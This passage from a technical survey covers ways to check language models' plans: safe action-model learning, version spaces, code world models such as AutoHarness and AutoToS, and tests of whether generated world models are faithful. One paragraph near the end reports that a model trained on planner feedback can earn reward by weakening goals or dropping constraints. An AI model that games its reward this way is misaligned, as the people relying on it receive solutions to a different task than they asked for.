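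The bound also concerns finding *some* plan, whereas a checker has to judge the particular plan it receives. A language model may reach the same goals in ways that the log doesn't contain, such as opening cupboards that are already open, and the bound doesn't limit how many of those plans the check rejects. If the traces were the language model's own successful plans, the same argument would show that, with probability 1 − δ, the check rejects at most a share ε of the language model's future working plans, as long as neither the kind of task nor the language model changes. Stern and Juba allow traces from any planner or person, so their proof permits this.

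They also calculate how likely it is that a plan exists when a planner finds none in the learned model. If a share μ of all problems is solvable, this probability can be as high as εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ). If ε is 5% and 90% of problems are solvable, it is at most 31%. A failed search in a safe model is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible.

### A strict model and a permissive one

SAM learning keeps only the most cautious model that fits the log. Aineto and Scala describe all the models that fit, a set called a version space in machine learning. This set can contain trillions of models, but its boundaries are enough to describe it. The strict boundary is the model that SAM learning returns, and the permissive boundary allows everything that the log doesn't rule out.

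In the permissive model, actions start with no preconditions and gain them only from failed attempts. When an action fails, at least one of its real preconditions must have been false, and the strict model still lists that precondition. Suppose the robot stands at the table and tries to take a cup from the closed cupboard. Two of the strict model's conditions for "take" were false, because the robot wasn't at the cupboard and the cupboard wasn't open. The permissive model now allows "take" only where at least one of those conditions holds. If the robot then also fails while standing at the closed cupboard, the closed door is the only remaining explanation, so "take" must require an open cupboard.

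Effects also have a lower and an upper bound. An action certainly has every effect that changed the state in some trace, and it may have any other effect that was true after every successful execution. Given trace A, for example, "go" might empty the hand, because the hand was empty after the only trip. The permissive model has to allow for "go" either emptying the hand or leaving it unchanged, so an action can have several outcomes. An ordinary validator can run the strict model, but the permissive one needs a program that tracks several possible states at once.

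Failed attempts also provide two signals that SAM learning can't get from successful traces alone. If the boundaries meet, only one model is left, and it is the true one. If no model is left, the log contains errors or lacks a relevant fact. For example, if a log doesn't record whether cupboards are open, "take" may succeed once and fail once in what looks like the same state. No set of preconditions fits both records, so no model is left.

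### A check with three verdicts

Every plan that works in the strict model works in the world, and every plan that works in the world works in the permissive model. Aineto and Scala prove both statements. They don't use the two models to judge plans from elsewhere, but a check with three verdicts follows directly:

- Accept the plan if the strict model accepts it.
- Reject the plan if the permissive model rejects it.
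- Otherwise, leave it undecided.

If the log meets the assumptions, both definite verdicts are always right. The table shows how the verdicts on the two cup plans change as the log grows.

| Log | Four steps, without "open" | Five steps, with "open" |
|---|---|---|
| traces A and B | undecided | undecided |
| traces A, B and C | undecided | accepted |
| A, B, C and a failed "take" at the closed cupboard | rejected | accepted |

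The bad plan stays undecided until the traces include a failure. With only successful traces, the permissive model has no preconditions, so it can reject a plan only for missing the goal, for example by leaving out the final "put". A robot's owner may not want to collect failures in a real kitchen, but an accurate simulator can provide them easily.

An undecided plan can go to a person or a simulator, and a trial there also improves the two models. If the doubtful action succeeds, the trial removes an unnecessary condition from the strict model, and if it fails, the trial adds a condition to the permissive model.

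It is an open question how many plans would end up undecided. Aineto and Scala tested their models on single actions in four competition domains, which they had made harder by adding irrelevant parameters to the actions. The permissive model was usually more accurate after a few examples and the strict one after many. The strict model did better in Blocksworld, where the real preconditions were so demanding that 882 random attempts failed and only 66 succeeded. The permissive model did better in domains where more attempts succeeded.

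Whole plans are harder to verify than single actions because the strict model has to allow every step. If it allowed 98% of working steps, and the steps were independent, it would accept only 67% of working 20-step plans. The check would leave the rest undecided, or wrongly reject them if it used only the strict model.

### Noisy, partial and numeric records

Real logs contain errors. Juba and colleagues expect their method could handle random misreadings if every fact had the same error rate or the rates were known, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. Safe learning seems impossible if the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the actions are also partly random, because a fact that is always true but sometimes misread then looks the same as one that is true most of the time.

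*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, a method that tolerates noisy observations by keeping a set of weighted hypotheses and choosing actions to test them. OHCAM can also learn effects that depend on the circumstances, which basic SAM learning can't, but it still needs to observe the full state.

*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) had already addressed missing observations with SLAF, an algorithm that builds a logical formula covering every set of action rules compatible with a partial log. The formula also represents a version space, and it never excludes the true rules. But Aineto and Scala point out that it is much less compact than their boundaries, and that extracting even one concrete model from it requires a logic solver.

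Recent methods mostly start from camera images, so they have to recognise the facts before they can learn from them. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) trains a neural network on images alone, without action labels. The network predicts the states, the actions and the domain model together. An optimisation program then corrects some of these predictions, changing as little as possible, so that they obey the logic of planning. For example, an action's preconditions must hold before the action takes place.

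*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests a system called NeSyAM on partly masked images. The masks are random in one condition and cover exactly the area that the action affects in another, as a robot's own arm might. NeSyAM performs well in both. However, the model it learns is a best guess, because it assigns each fact its most probable role in an action (precondition, effect or neither). A plan that passes a check against this model is therefore not guaranteed to work.

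Some logs contain only the names of the actions. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) trains transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on such sequences and then extracts preconditions and effects from them. These refer to facts that the network learns during training, which don't correspond to "cupboard open" or any other fact in a user's problem file. The researchers connect the two by adding to the traces artificial actions that set or test a named fact.

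Safe learning handles numbers more easily. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) presents N-SAM, an algorithm that learns numeric preconditions as the convex hull of the observed values, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. If the robot has made trips with its battery at 30%, 55% and 80%, the model allows trips at any battery level from 30% to 80%.

This is safe if the real preconditions are linear inequalities, such as "charge of at least 20%". The values that satisfy such inequalities also form a region without dents, so any region spanned by successful examples lies inside it. N-SAM uses linear regression to find numeric effects, such as the charge a trip uses, and with enough varied examples only one solution fits. The learned model can seem unreasonably strict, since the one in the example does not allow a robot with a full battery to leave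 the table.

### Adding a language model's guesses

Traces alone don't show whether an action requires a condition or the condition just happened to hold each time the action was taken. A language model can probably infer this in many cases, because it was trained on enough text to infer, for example, that walking doesn't require an empty hand. The two sources should therefore work well together.

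Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, compared language models with the repair program by Lin et al. on 12 competition domains with errors added at random. The program, which works from known good and bad plans, always gave the right result on those plans, but often by making the wrong changes. Its repairs scored 0.49 on a measure of agreement with the true corrections, where 1 is perfect. The language model GLM 5.2 scored 0.87, though it was given no plans and relied only on the names of the actions and facts.

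GLM's repaired domains still gave the wrong result on 18% of the test plans, averaged over the domains. Including the plans in the prompt raised the best pass rate to 92%, achieved by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that model passed only 6% in the Thoughtful domain. The domains are public, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest letting a language model rank possible repairs while a program makes sure that every test passes, but they haven't built such a system.

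A version space would be a natural basis for building a domain model with a language model. Every choice of preconditions and effects between the two boundaries fits the whole log, so the language model could choose among them without contradicting any trace. For example, it might drop the requirement that the hand be empty for "go" and keep the requirement that the cupboard be open for "take". Plans that passed a check against the resulting model would no longer be certain to work, but the model could be wrong only about conditions that the log leaves open.

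Traces can also fill gaps in written descriptions. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, had language models write preconditions and effects for 100 invented software tools, such as a calendar search. When the models had only the documentation, their preconditions were almost perfect, but many of their effects were wrong. This is the reverse of the pattern in ALPSBench, probably because a tool's documentation lists the inputs it needs. For example, the documentation described the calendar search as returning a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. A trace of the search shows that the identifier is available afterwards.

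These descriptions then determined which tool an agent could use next. The descriptions that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation led to the right tool in 84% of 283 steps, and adding traces raised this to 100%. In a further test, four language models acting as agents completed 98% of 102 tasks with the learned descriptions, 99% with handwritten ones and 78% when they could choose freely among all the tools. The traces came mostly from correct solutions in the same benchmark, and the tools only simulated their results, so real software would be a harder test.

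### Learned models as checkers of language models' plans

Very little published work checks a language model's plans against a model learned from traces, and the closest systems don't use safe learning or version spaces. The household system in *PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) comes nearest to an ordinary validator. A language model guesses the preconditions and effects of actions, and the system raises or lowers its confidence in each guess as actions succeed or fail. Before executing a new plan from the language model, the system checks the first five steps against its current domain model.

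On household tasks in the ALFRED simulator, PSALM-V succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 planning directly. A domain model that Claude wrote in one attempt scored 76 out of 100 for accuracy, but a planner using it completed no tasks. PSALM-V's domain model scored 91. A classical planner produced PSALM-V's final plans, so the 74% doesn't measure how well the five-step check worked. The system also has to fail to learn, so it can't be used where even one failure is unacceptable.

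*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has a language model predict whether each action will succeed and uses traces to correct the predictions. Another prompt turns the traces into rules, such as that making an item fails without a table nearby, and then into short Python functions. The system keeps the functions that correct the most wrong predictions. After four rounds, an agent that revised its actions according to the system's feedback completed 98% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. If no rule applies, the system uses the language model's prediction, so it can approve an unfamiliar action based on a guess. SAM learning would not allow that action until it had succeeded in a trace.

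New systems can still use handwritten rules. *SAGE* (2026) describes a checker that blocks any household action with an unmet precondition before a simulated robot attempts it. The researchers wrote the checker's rules, about 250 lines of code, by hand from the simulator's list of actions.

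## Program checkers refined by trial in an environment

Language models can also write rule checkers of this kind as ordinary programs and correct them by trial and error. The program predicts which actions are possible, an environment such as a game or simulator accepts or rejects those actions, and the language model rewrites the program where the predictions don't match the results. Most of this research uses games, because a game always judges moves correctly and an illegal move does no damage. Carter Wendelken of Google DeepMind makes this point in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026), and adds that experiments are much harder without a true environment to generate data.

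### A world model in Python

A code world model has functions that return the legal actions, the next state and whether the game or task is over. For the cup problem, the program could store the robot's position, the place of each item and a list of open containers. The action "take" then needs two short functions:

```python
def can_take(state, item, box):
    return (state["robot"] == box
            and box in state["open"]
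            and state["place"][item] == box
            and "hand" not in state["place"].values())

def take(state, item, box):
    new = deepcopy(state)
    new["place"][item] = "hand"
    return new
```

The household planner in *TESS* (2026) uses a language model to write one precondition function and one effect function for each type of action. A few dozen types cover everything the simulated household allows. With a goal test added, a short loop can step through a plan using these functions, as VAL does with a PDDL file.

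*CASSANDRA* (2026) adds functions for changes that happen whatever the agent does, such as the payment of fixed salaries in a business simulation. Keeping all these functions separate makes repairs easier, because the language model can rewrite only the faulty one.

### Ten games

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten games, four of them newly invented. For each game, Gemini received the rules in English and records of five matches played with random moves. A script turned each recorded move into unit tests, which are automatic checks with a known answer. One test might check that the program computes the same next state as the record, and another that it treats the recorded move as legal. When a test failed, Gemini received the error report and rewrote the program. This repeated until every test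 passed or Gemini had been called 500 times.

The researchers then tested the programs on 10,000 moves from other games. They also connected each program to Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible continuations before each move. This player met Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in 200 matches per game. A player forfeited by making an illegal move, crashing or running out of time. The results for the five games without hidden information were as follows:

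| Game | Tests passed on new moves | Average calls to Gemini | Wins out of 200 | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 16.8 | 200 | 200 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 2.0 | 200 | 3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2.0 | 5 (195 draws) | 0 |
| Larger tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 2.4 | 182 | 0 |
| Chess variant (new) | 100% | 5.2 | 200 | 189 |

Nearly all the wins in backgammon and the chess variant were forfeits, so they reflect Gemini's grasp of the rules much more than the quality of play. The generated programs roughly matched the same search method running on the true rules in four of the games, but won only 15 of 200 backgammon matches against it. Lehrach and colleagues don't explain this. The backgammon program may have lacked a rule that seldom matters in random play. Aguilar Martín (2026) found in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* that a program missing such a rule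 can still pass every sampled test.

Games with hidden cards or pieces were harder. Four of the five programs passed at least 98% of the tests on new moves, but the one for gin rummy passed only about three quarters. The player using that program still beat Gemini, because Gemini forfeited almost every match. Against the search with the true rules, it forfeited 94% of its matches. Even a low error rate adds up over a long game. The programs for Hand of War, an invented card game, passed 98% of the tests, yet the player using them forfeited 50 of 200 matches against Gemini. Hand of War was the only one of the ten games in which Gemini did better than the player using the generated programs.

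These games also need a function that guesses what the player can't see, because the search has to start from a complete state. To test a guess, the program replays it and compares the result with what the player saw. A match shows that the guess is possible, not that it is likely. A robot planning around the contents of a closed cupboard would need a similar function.

### AutoHarness: checking one move at a time

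Some checks don't need a full set of rules. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoHarness* that 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, in a Kaggle chess contest came from illegal moves. Murphy (2026) reports in *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* that 84% of Flash's moves in a text version of chess were legal. If the moves were independent, Flash would have a 17% chance of making ten legal moves in a row and a 3% chance of making twenty.

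A harness is the code that connects a language model to its task. Lou and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had Flash write its own, with two functions. The checker, `is_legal_action`, takes the board and a move as text and returns true or false, and `propose_action` returns a move that should be legal. During a match, Flash chooses a move and the checker tests it. If the result is false, Flash receives a warning and chooses again. Murphy calls such a checker a "partial world model" because it predicts only whether a move is valid, not what happens next.

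Flash improved the two functions through a tree search, in which each node is a version of the code and each branch is a rewrite of it. The search uses Thompson sampling to choose which version to rewrite. This is a compromise between always rewriting the best version so far, which could get stuck on a flawed design, and picking versions at random, which would waste most attempts. The search keeps a probability distribution over how promising each version is, draws one random number from each distribution, and rewrites the version with the highest number. Versions with a high score, here the share of legal moves, usually get high numbers. Versions with few rewrites so far have wider distributions, so they sometimes get the highest number too.

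Before each rewrite, the code played ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps and stopped at an illegal move or a crash. Flash then received up to five failed steps with their error messages. Which function it had to rewrite depended on the checker's answer and the environment's response:

| Checker's answer | Environment | Function to rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| legal | accepts the move | none |
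| legal | refuses the move | both |
| illegal | refuses the move | only `propose_action` |
| illegal | accepts the move | no rule stated |

Lou and colleagues refined program checkers this way for 145 one-player and two-player games from the collection TextArena, after removing the lists of available moves that some games print. For the 32 games they later used in matches, the search took 14.5 rewrites on average. Chess took 64, and several games took only one. A small version of the board game Breakthrough took 136 rewrites while the standard version took two, so luck probably plays a large part. In ten new test runs per game, each with 1,000 steps, every move was legal in all 145 games.

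With its harness, Flash beat the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, winning 56% of the matches and losing 38%. In 16 one-player games, it averaged a reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the harness.

### What a 100% legal-move rate shows

If each test step were independent, 10,000 steps without an illegal move would put the true rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But in the one-player matches, Flash with its harness made illegal moves in 7 of the 16 games.

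| Game | Legal moves, Flash alone | Legal moves, with harness | Reward, Flash alone | Reward, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 0.107 | 0.162 |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 0.325 | 0.782 |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 88.7% | 100% | 0.637 | 0.686 |

In the Fifteen Puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order, 3.4% of the moves were illegal, more than a hundred times the bound from the test runs. This is probably because the code proposed the moves in the test runs, whereas Flash proposed them in the matches and made mistakes that the code never made. The harness may instead have stopped retrying after several rejected moves and let an illegal one through. Either way, a checker for language models' plans needs testing on moves that language models propose.

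The legal-move rate also doesn't detect when a checker rejects good moves, because it counts only the moves that were played. Suppose a checker for the cup kitchen accepts only "go". The robot walks back and forth between the table and the cupboard for 1,000 steps. Every step is legal, so the checker scores 100%. In domain-model terms, the rate measures false acceptances but not false rejections.

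The published repair rule has the same gap, since it does not cover a legal move that the checker rejects. But Wendelken says in his talk that the feedback included whether the checker was correct in each instance, so the actual system may have handled this case.

The match results suggest that the checkers didn't often refuse good moves. If they had, Flash would probably have played worse with a harness than without one, but its average reward fell in only one of the 16 one-player games, Bandit. However, a player denied the best move may still win with the second best. A script could test this directly in minutes by running the checker on every move in the lists of available moves that Lou and colleagues removed, and counting the refusals.

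Stronger models need this kind of check less. Without any harness, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 one-player games, though 22% of its moves in Peg Jump were illegal.

### From legal steps to a plan that reaches its goal

GPT-5.2 made only legal moves in the Fifteen Puzzle but scored 0.183 out of 1. Legal moves can make no progress toward the goal, like the robot's walks between the table and the cupboard, or they can make the goal unreachable. In Sokoban, pushing a box into a corner is legal, but no later move can get it out.

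A legality checker can't test a plan in advance either, because it needs the current board to judge a move and can't compute the board that follows. It would stop the robot from reaching into a closed cupboard, but only once the robot was standing in front of it. This does no harm in the cup problem, but if an early step can't be undone, the robot may ruin the task before the checker rejects a move.

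Checking a whole plan therefore takes a function for the next state and a test for the goal. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) present AutoToS, a method in which a language model writes both. The successor function, succ, takes a state *s* and returns every possible action together with the state it leads to. The goal test takes a state and returns true or false. If f(s, a) is the state that action *a* really leads to, the two functions can be sound, complete, both or neither:

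- The successor function is **sound** if everything it returns is real, so succ(s) ⊆ {⟨a, f(s, a)⟩}. It is **complete** if it leaves nothing out, so succ(s) ⊇ {⟨a, f(s, a)⟩}.
- The goal test is sound if it never accepts a state that isn't a goal, and complete if it accepts every state that is.

A plan passes if each state it reaches is a successor of the previous one and the last state passes the goal test. The checker accepts no invalid plans if the successor function and goal test are sound, and rejects no valid plans if they are complete. AutoToS tests for both properties, but the legal-move rate in AutoHarness concerns only soundness.

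One of the test domains is the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic until only 24 is left. After the language model has written both functions, AutoToS proceeds in three steps:

1. It runs the goal test on states with known answers. [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] isn't, because a number is left over.
2. It plugs both functions into an ordinary search program and solves a few example problems. Along the way, it checks that the functions finish within a second, that they don't alter the state they receive, and that each step passes a simple plausibility test. In the 24 Game, each step must leave exactly one number fewer.
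3. It checks whether the successor function returns some known successors. From [6, 6, 6, 6], for instance, a player can reach [6, 6, 12] and [1, 6, 6].

Each failure produces a message that includes the state involved, and the language model has to explain the mistake before it rewrites the function. The model gets at most ten calls per function. People still supply the tests, but they need to know only the problem, not how to debug code.

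Cao and colleagues tried five language models from 2024 on five domains, with five attempts each. With all the tests switched on, the best attempt solved every problem in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and domain. In 17 combinations, the attempts that passed the tests solved 100% of the problems on average. GPT-4o needed between 2 and 5.8 calls per domain, where the minimum is two because there are two functions. An earlier version of the method, in which a human expert gave GPT-4 the feedback, needed about as many calls.

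In the 24 Game, the programs written by Llama 3.1 405B solved 75% of the problems at first, 93% after the soundness tests and 100% after the completeness tests. A search doesn't need every move, but it fails if the successor function leaves out one that the solution needs. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) reports that soundness is important for planning while completeness is not always necessary. Completeness matters more for a checker than for a planner, because the plan a checker receives may use the missing move.

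Some of the bugs resemble the flaws in generated PDDL. Three of the models wrote Blocksworld programs that let the hand lift a block off another while already holding one. The new block overwrote the held one, which vanished from the world. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B let the player push stones onto other stones, although the prompt explained what counts as a free cell. Without the plausibility test, this program passed all its unit tests but solved none of the problems. The plausibility test for Sokoban, which checks that no two objects share a cell, would have caught the error.

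A plausibility test can catch only errors that produce an odd-looking state. The Blocksworld test compares the number of blocks with nothing on top to the number of blocks on the table. It would miss the vanishing block, because both numbers stay the same. In the cup kitchen, a program without the open-cupboard condition would produce a state in which the robot holds the cup and the cupboard is closed. That state would not look odd, because the robot could have closed the door afterwards.

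Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test does not guarantee soundness or completeness, so they validated every solution separately, using VAL and handwritten PDDL files for Blocksworld and Sokoban. The 100% scores show that the method can produce correct programs, but identifying them required an independent check.

### Code or PDDL

Code can express more than PDDL. The rule that a dishwasher holds at most twelve items takes one short comparison in Python, whereas basic PDDL, which has only true and false facts, needs a clumsy workaround. Some worlds can hardly be modeled in PDDL at all. *Classical Planning with Simulators*, by Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner, used Atari video games, which have no compact PDDL description, so the planner had to run the game itself to find out what each action did.

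Francès, Ramírez and colleagues (2017), in *Purely Declarative Action Representations are Overrated*, built planners that had access to states and goals but not to the preconditions and effects of actions. These planners matched the best classical planners on standard problems. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that combines the two formats, planning in PDDL at a high level and using generated Python functions for the details.

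Code prevents some errors and adds others. In the Python version of the cup problem, the robot's position is a single value, so the robot can't be in two places at once, as it could in GPT-3.5-Turbo's PDDL model. But the same feature caused the vanishing block in Blocksworld, because a new value silently replaces the old one. A program can also crash or run forever. And if `take` used Python's `copy` instead of `deepcopy`, the old and new states would share one record of where things are. Taking the cup in the new state would also move it in the old one, which would break a search that returns to earlier states.

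Someone who knows PDDL can inspect it more easily than a program, because each action has one list of preconditions and one list of effects. In a program, a condition may be buried in a helper function, as it was in Llama's Sokoban code. The Minesweeper program in *AutoHarness* assumes, deep inside a long function, that the board has ten mines. But far more people can read Python than PDDL.

VAL also names the unmet precondition when it rejects a plan, whereas `is_legal_action` returns only "False". A modeller could ask the language model for a function that returns a reason, but the model would have to write every reason correctly too.

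Programs differ from PDDL models most in what can be proved about them. A basic PDDL problem has a finite number of states and a fixed form, so a planner can in principle prove that no plan gets the cup without opening the cupboard. The earlier proofs about loosened models and safe learning also depend on this form, because they compare lists of preconditions and effects. No general method can determine even whether an arbitrary program will finish.

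In a small world, a computer can check a program in every reachable state. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe program with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states and found no error that could affect play. This proves the program correct, but the comparison requires another program that is correct. Exhaustive checking also quickly becomes impractical, since the board game Trike has more than three million reachable states.

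Most programs get much weaker checks. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), "verified" means the code has passed syntax checks, trial runs and tests of declared invariants, which are conditions that should always hold. A program that leaves out the cupboard door could still pass all three.

Even a real proof applies only to the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives an example from software security, in which a language model writes a small test program around a piece of driver code and an analyser searches it for bugs. The language model might write the test program so that an input is always between 0 and 16. This holds in normal use, but an attacker could send a negative number. The analyser would then correctly prove that the test program is free of the bug, but the real driver would still have it.

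## Testing whether a generated model is faithful

A computer can check within seconds whether a generated model runs, but a model that runs without errors may still describe the wrong world. Another test is to compare it with a reference model that an expert wrote for the same world. Benchmarks include reference models, but most real settings, such as kitchens, don't have one. A person usually has to judge whether the model captures the situation described in English, because two experts may model the same situation differently without either being wrong.

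### Models that run but don't match

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models write world models and tested the results for all three properties. The world models were written as partially observable stochastic games, which, unlike basic PDDL, allow several players, actions with random outcomes, and players who may see only part of the state. The researchers wrote reference models for nine small games, and each language model wrote three versions of each game, giving 135 programs.

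Of these, 134 ran and passed an automatic audit, which checked, for example, that the probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to one. Only 28 of the 134 matched the reference exactly. To measure how far off the others were, Djaffal and colleagues calculated a structural score:

1. They pair up the players, states and actions of the two models, so that different names or a different order don't matter.
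2. They follow both models for up to three transitions from the initial state.
3. They calculate a match score from where each action leads, with what probability, and where the game ends.
4. They divide the match score by the score the reference gets when compared with itself. This is the coverage, C. Dividing by the generated model's score against itself gives the precision, P.
5. They combine the two into F1 = 2CP / (C + P), which is 1 for a perfect match.

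Suppose the reference has four transitions and the generated model has six, three of which match the reference. If every transition counts equally, coverage is 3/4, precision is 3/6 and F1 is 0.6. The real programs had a mean F1 of 0.366, and half scored below 0.18.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 |
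| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 |

Precision was lower than coverage for all five, so the programs tended to contain too much. In a bidding game with two possible bids, one of Claude's programs allowed four, although the game's description ruled out invented amounts. The program grew to 101 states and had an F1 of 0.04. A check against it would pass a plan that makes an illegal bid.

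### Why a low score may not be an error

A different level of detail also lowers the score. Suppose an expert models opening the cupboard as one action, and a language model splits it into gripping the handle and pulling the door. The robot can run the same errands in both models, but the generated one has an extra state and an extra transition. This also pushes a later step past the three-transition limit, so part of the reference has no counterpart.

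Djaffal and colleagues tested their scoring on ten simple worlds with models they had written by hand. These should all have scored close to 1, but three scored between 0.68 and 0.78. They attribute the low scores to finer branching in the hand-written models. That doesn't quite fit their definitions, because extra detail should mainly lower precision, but coverage fell further. Whatever the cause, a model with nothing wrong in it can score 0.7.

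The number of faithful programs could therefore be well above 28. It could also be below 28, since an exact match covers only the first three transitions and a program may get the fourth wrong.

The choice of game affected the scores more than the choice of language model. The average was 0.10 for one game and 0.63 for another. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that there are several reasonable ways to model the low-scoring games. The same pattern would appear if all five language models misread those games in the same way, and the scores are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

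Agreement between repeated attempts was also a poor guide to faithfulness. In 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game, the three generated programs were equivalent to each other, but all three matched the reference in only four.

All requests in the game test ran with reasoning switched off, and the figures count only first attempts. The same language models would probably do better with reasoning switched on and a chance to revise.

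### Situations without a reference

Djaffal and colleagues also used open-ended situations, such as a robot dividing scarce resources between people. These have no single correct model, so the researchers compared the programs with lists of features they expected. Of the 135 programs, 104 ran, and four of the five language models now left out too much. Between 77% and 86% of the features they included were expected, but they included only 21% to 38% of the expected features.

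A second automatic test used a checklist of things a model should contain or avoid. All 135 game programs passed, including the one that had failed the audit. The researchers want people to label features of each situation as necessary, plausible or wrong, so that reviewers can penalise omissions and inventions but not legitimate variation. They haven't done this yet, so their results give little indication of how many programs captured the situation.

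A checklist can overlook differences between world models that affect whether a plan passes. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel office receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence attached. When the prompt placed the office in India, the world model Llama generated let the robot go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. When the prompt gave a different location, the same complaint led through a chain of 16 states. A plan to punish the manager straight away would get different results from the two world models. But across all the cultural scenarios, naming the country changed no language model's average checklist score by more than 0.019.

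Djaffal and colleagues suggest that the location changed the model, but they had only one sample per condition. Identical requests had produced different programs in the game test, so chance could also explain the difference.

### Plans that pass VAL and fail in the simulator

Someone checking plans may not care about the generated model's structure as long as its verdicts are right. A more direct test is to take plans that work in the generated model and run them in the reference. In *LAPI(S)2*, Musumeci, Drid and colleagues (2026) did this with a system that writes PDDL from an English description, finds a plan with Fast Downward and checks it with VAL. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 problems from each of seven competition domains.

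All 140 plans passed VAL in their generated models, and 102 of them (73%) ran in a simulator with the reference rules.

| Domain | Plans that passed VAL | Plans that ran in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Barman | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grippers | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Termes | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Floortile | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Tyreworld | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
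| Storage | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

Every plan passed VAL, as expected, because Fast Downward had found each one in the same model that VAL checked it against. In the Storage domain, about two-thirds of the plans VAL approved then failed.

The 73% also depended on a reference simulator, which most users wouldn't have. While the system was revising its models, it ran plans in the simulator and received the errors as feedback. A user who had such a simulator could test the plan in it directly.

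Musumeci and colleagues report that every other method they tried scored 0% in the simulator. They conclude that only feedback from the simulator produces plans that work, but the zeros are questionable. One of the methods, LLM+P, starts from the reference domain and writes only the problem file, so its action rules were correct. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the plans directly, and it had solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' competition tasks.

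Mismatched names are a more likely explanation. A generated domain may call an action `grab` where the simulator uses `pick-up`, or call a block `red-block` instead of `b1`. The simulator then rejects the first step of a good plan. Musumeci and colleagues' system uses a language model to translate its names into the simulator's, and they don't say that the other methods had the same help. If those methods didn't, the 0% mostly measures whether the names matched. Translation mistakes may also have caused some of the main system's 38 failures.

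Training a language model on a planner's feedback can create a similar gap. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write PDDL, with a planner's results as the only outside feedback. They point out that a model can earn this reward by making the task easier, either by weakening the goal or by dropping a constraint. They designed their method to discourage this. The trained model solved 70.8% of the tasks and solved 66.3% faithfully, so about one in 16 of its solutions was for a different task.

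### Comparing two models by their plans

Running a generated model's plans in a simulator reveals what the model wrongly allows, but not which good plans it would reject, because those plans never reach the simulator. In 2024, Oswald and colleagues therefore proposed testing in both directions, by also checking whether the generated model accepts plans known to work. ALPSBench later used this method.

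They also considered simply counting the entries that differ. For an action *a* in the reference and its counterpart *a*′ in the generated model, the count is

|pre(a) △ pre(a′)| + |add(a) △ add(a′)| + |del(a) △ del(a′)|

where △ picks out the entries that are in one set but not in the other. Oswald and colleagues consider this a poor measure of quality because some differences have no effect. The superfluous condition that SAM learning gave "take", that the robot isn't already holding the cup, adds one to the count without changing any verdict. Leaving out the open cupboard also adds one, and that lets the bad four-step plan through.

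Comparing plans ignores harmless differences and also shows whether a harmful one makes the generated model too strict or too permissive.

The test uses up to 100 of the shortest plans for each problem, which can expose errors that the single shortest plan misses. Suppose the generated "take" doesn't record that the hand is now full. The shortest plan for the cup is still the same five steps in both models. But one of the slightly longer plans opens the cupboard, takes the cup and then opens the cupboard again. The generated model allows this because it still lists the hand as empty, while the reference model rejects it.

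If the two models disagree on any plan, they are certainly different. If they agree on every plan tested, they may still differ on untested problems or on plans longer than the first hundred. Oswald and colleagues suggest looking for these hidden differences first in the models with the highest count of differing entries.

Both models must also use the same names. Oswald and colleagues gave the language models a list of the available predicates and counted a wrong action name as an error. This avoids the problem in *LAPI(S)2*, but a model that splits "open" into two actions would still fail, even if it described the kitchen well.

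### What an acceptance gate lets through

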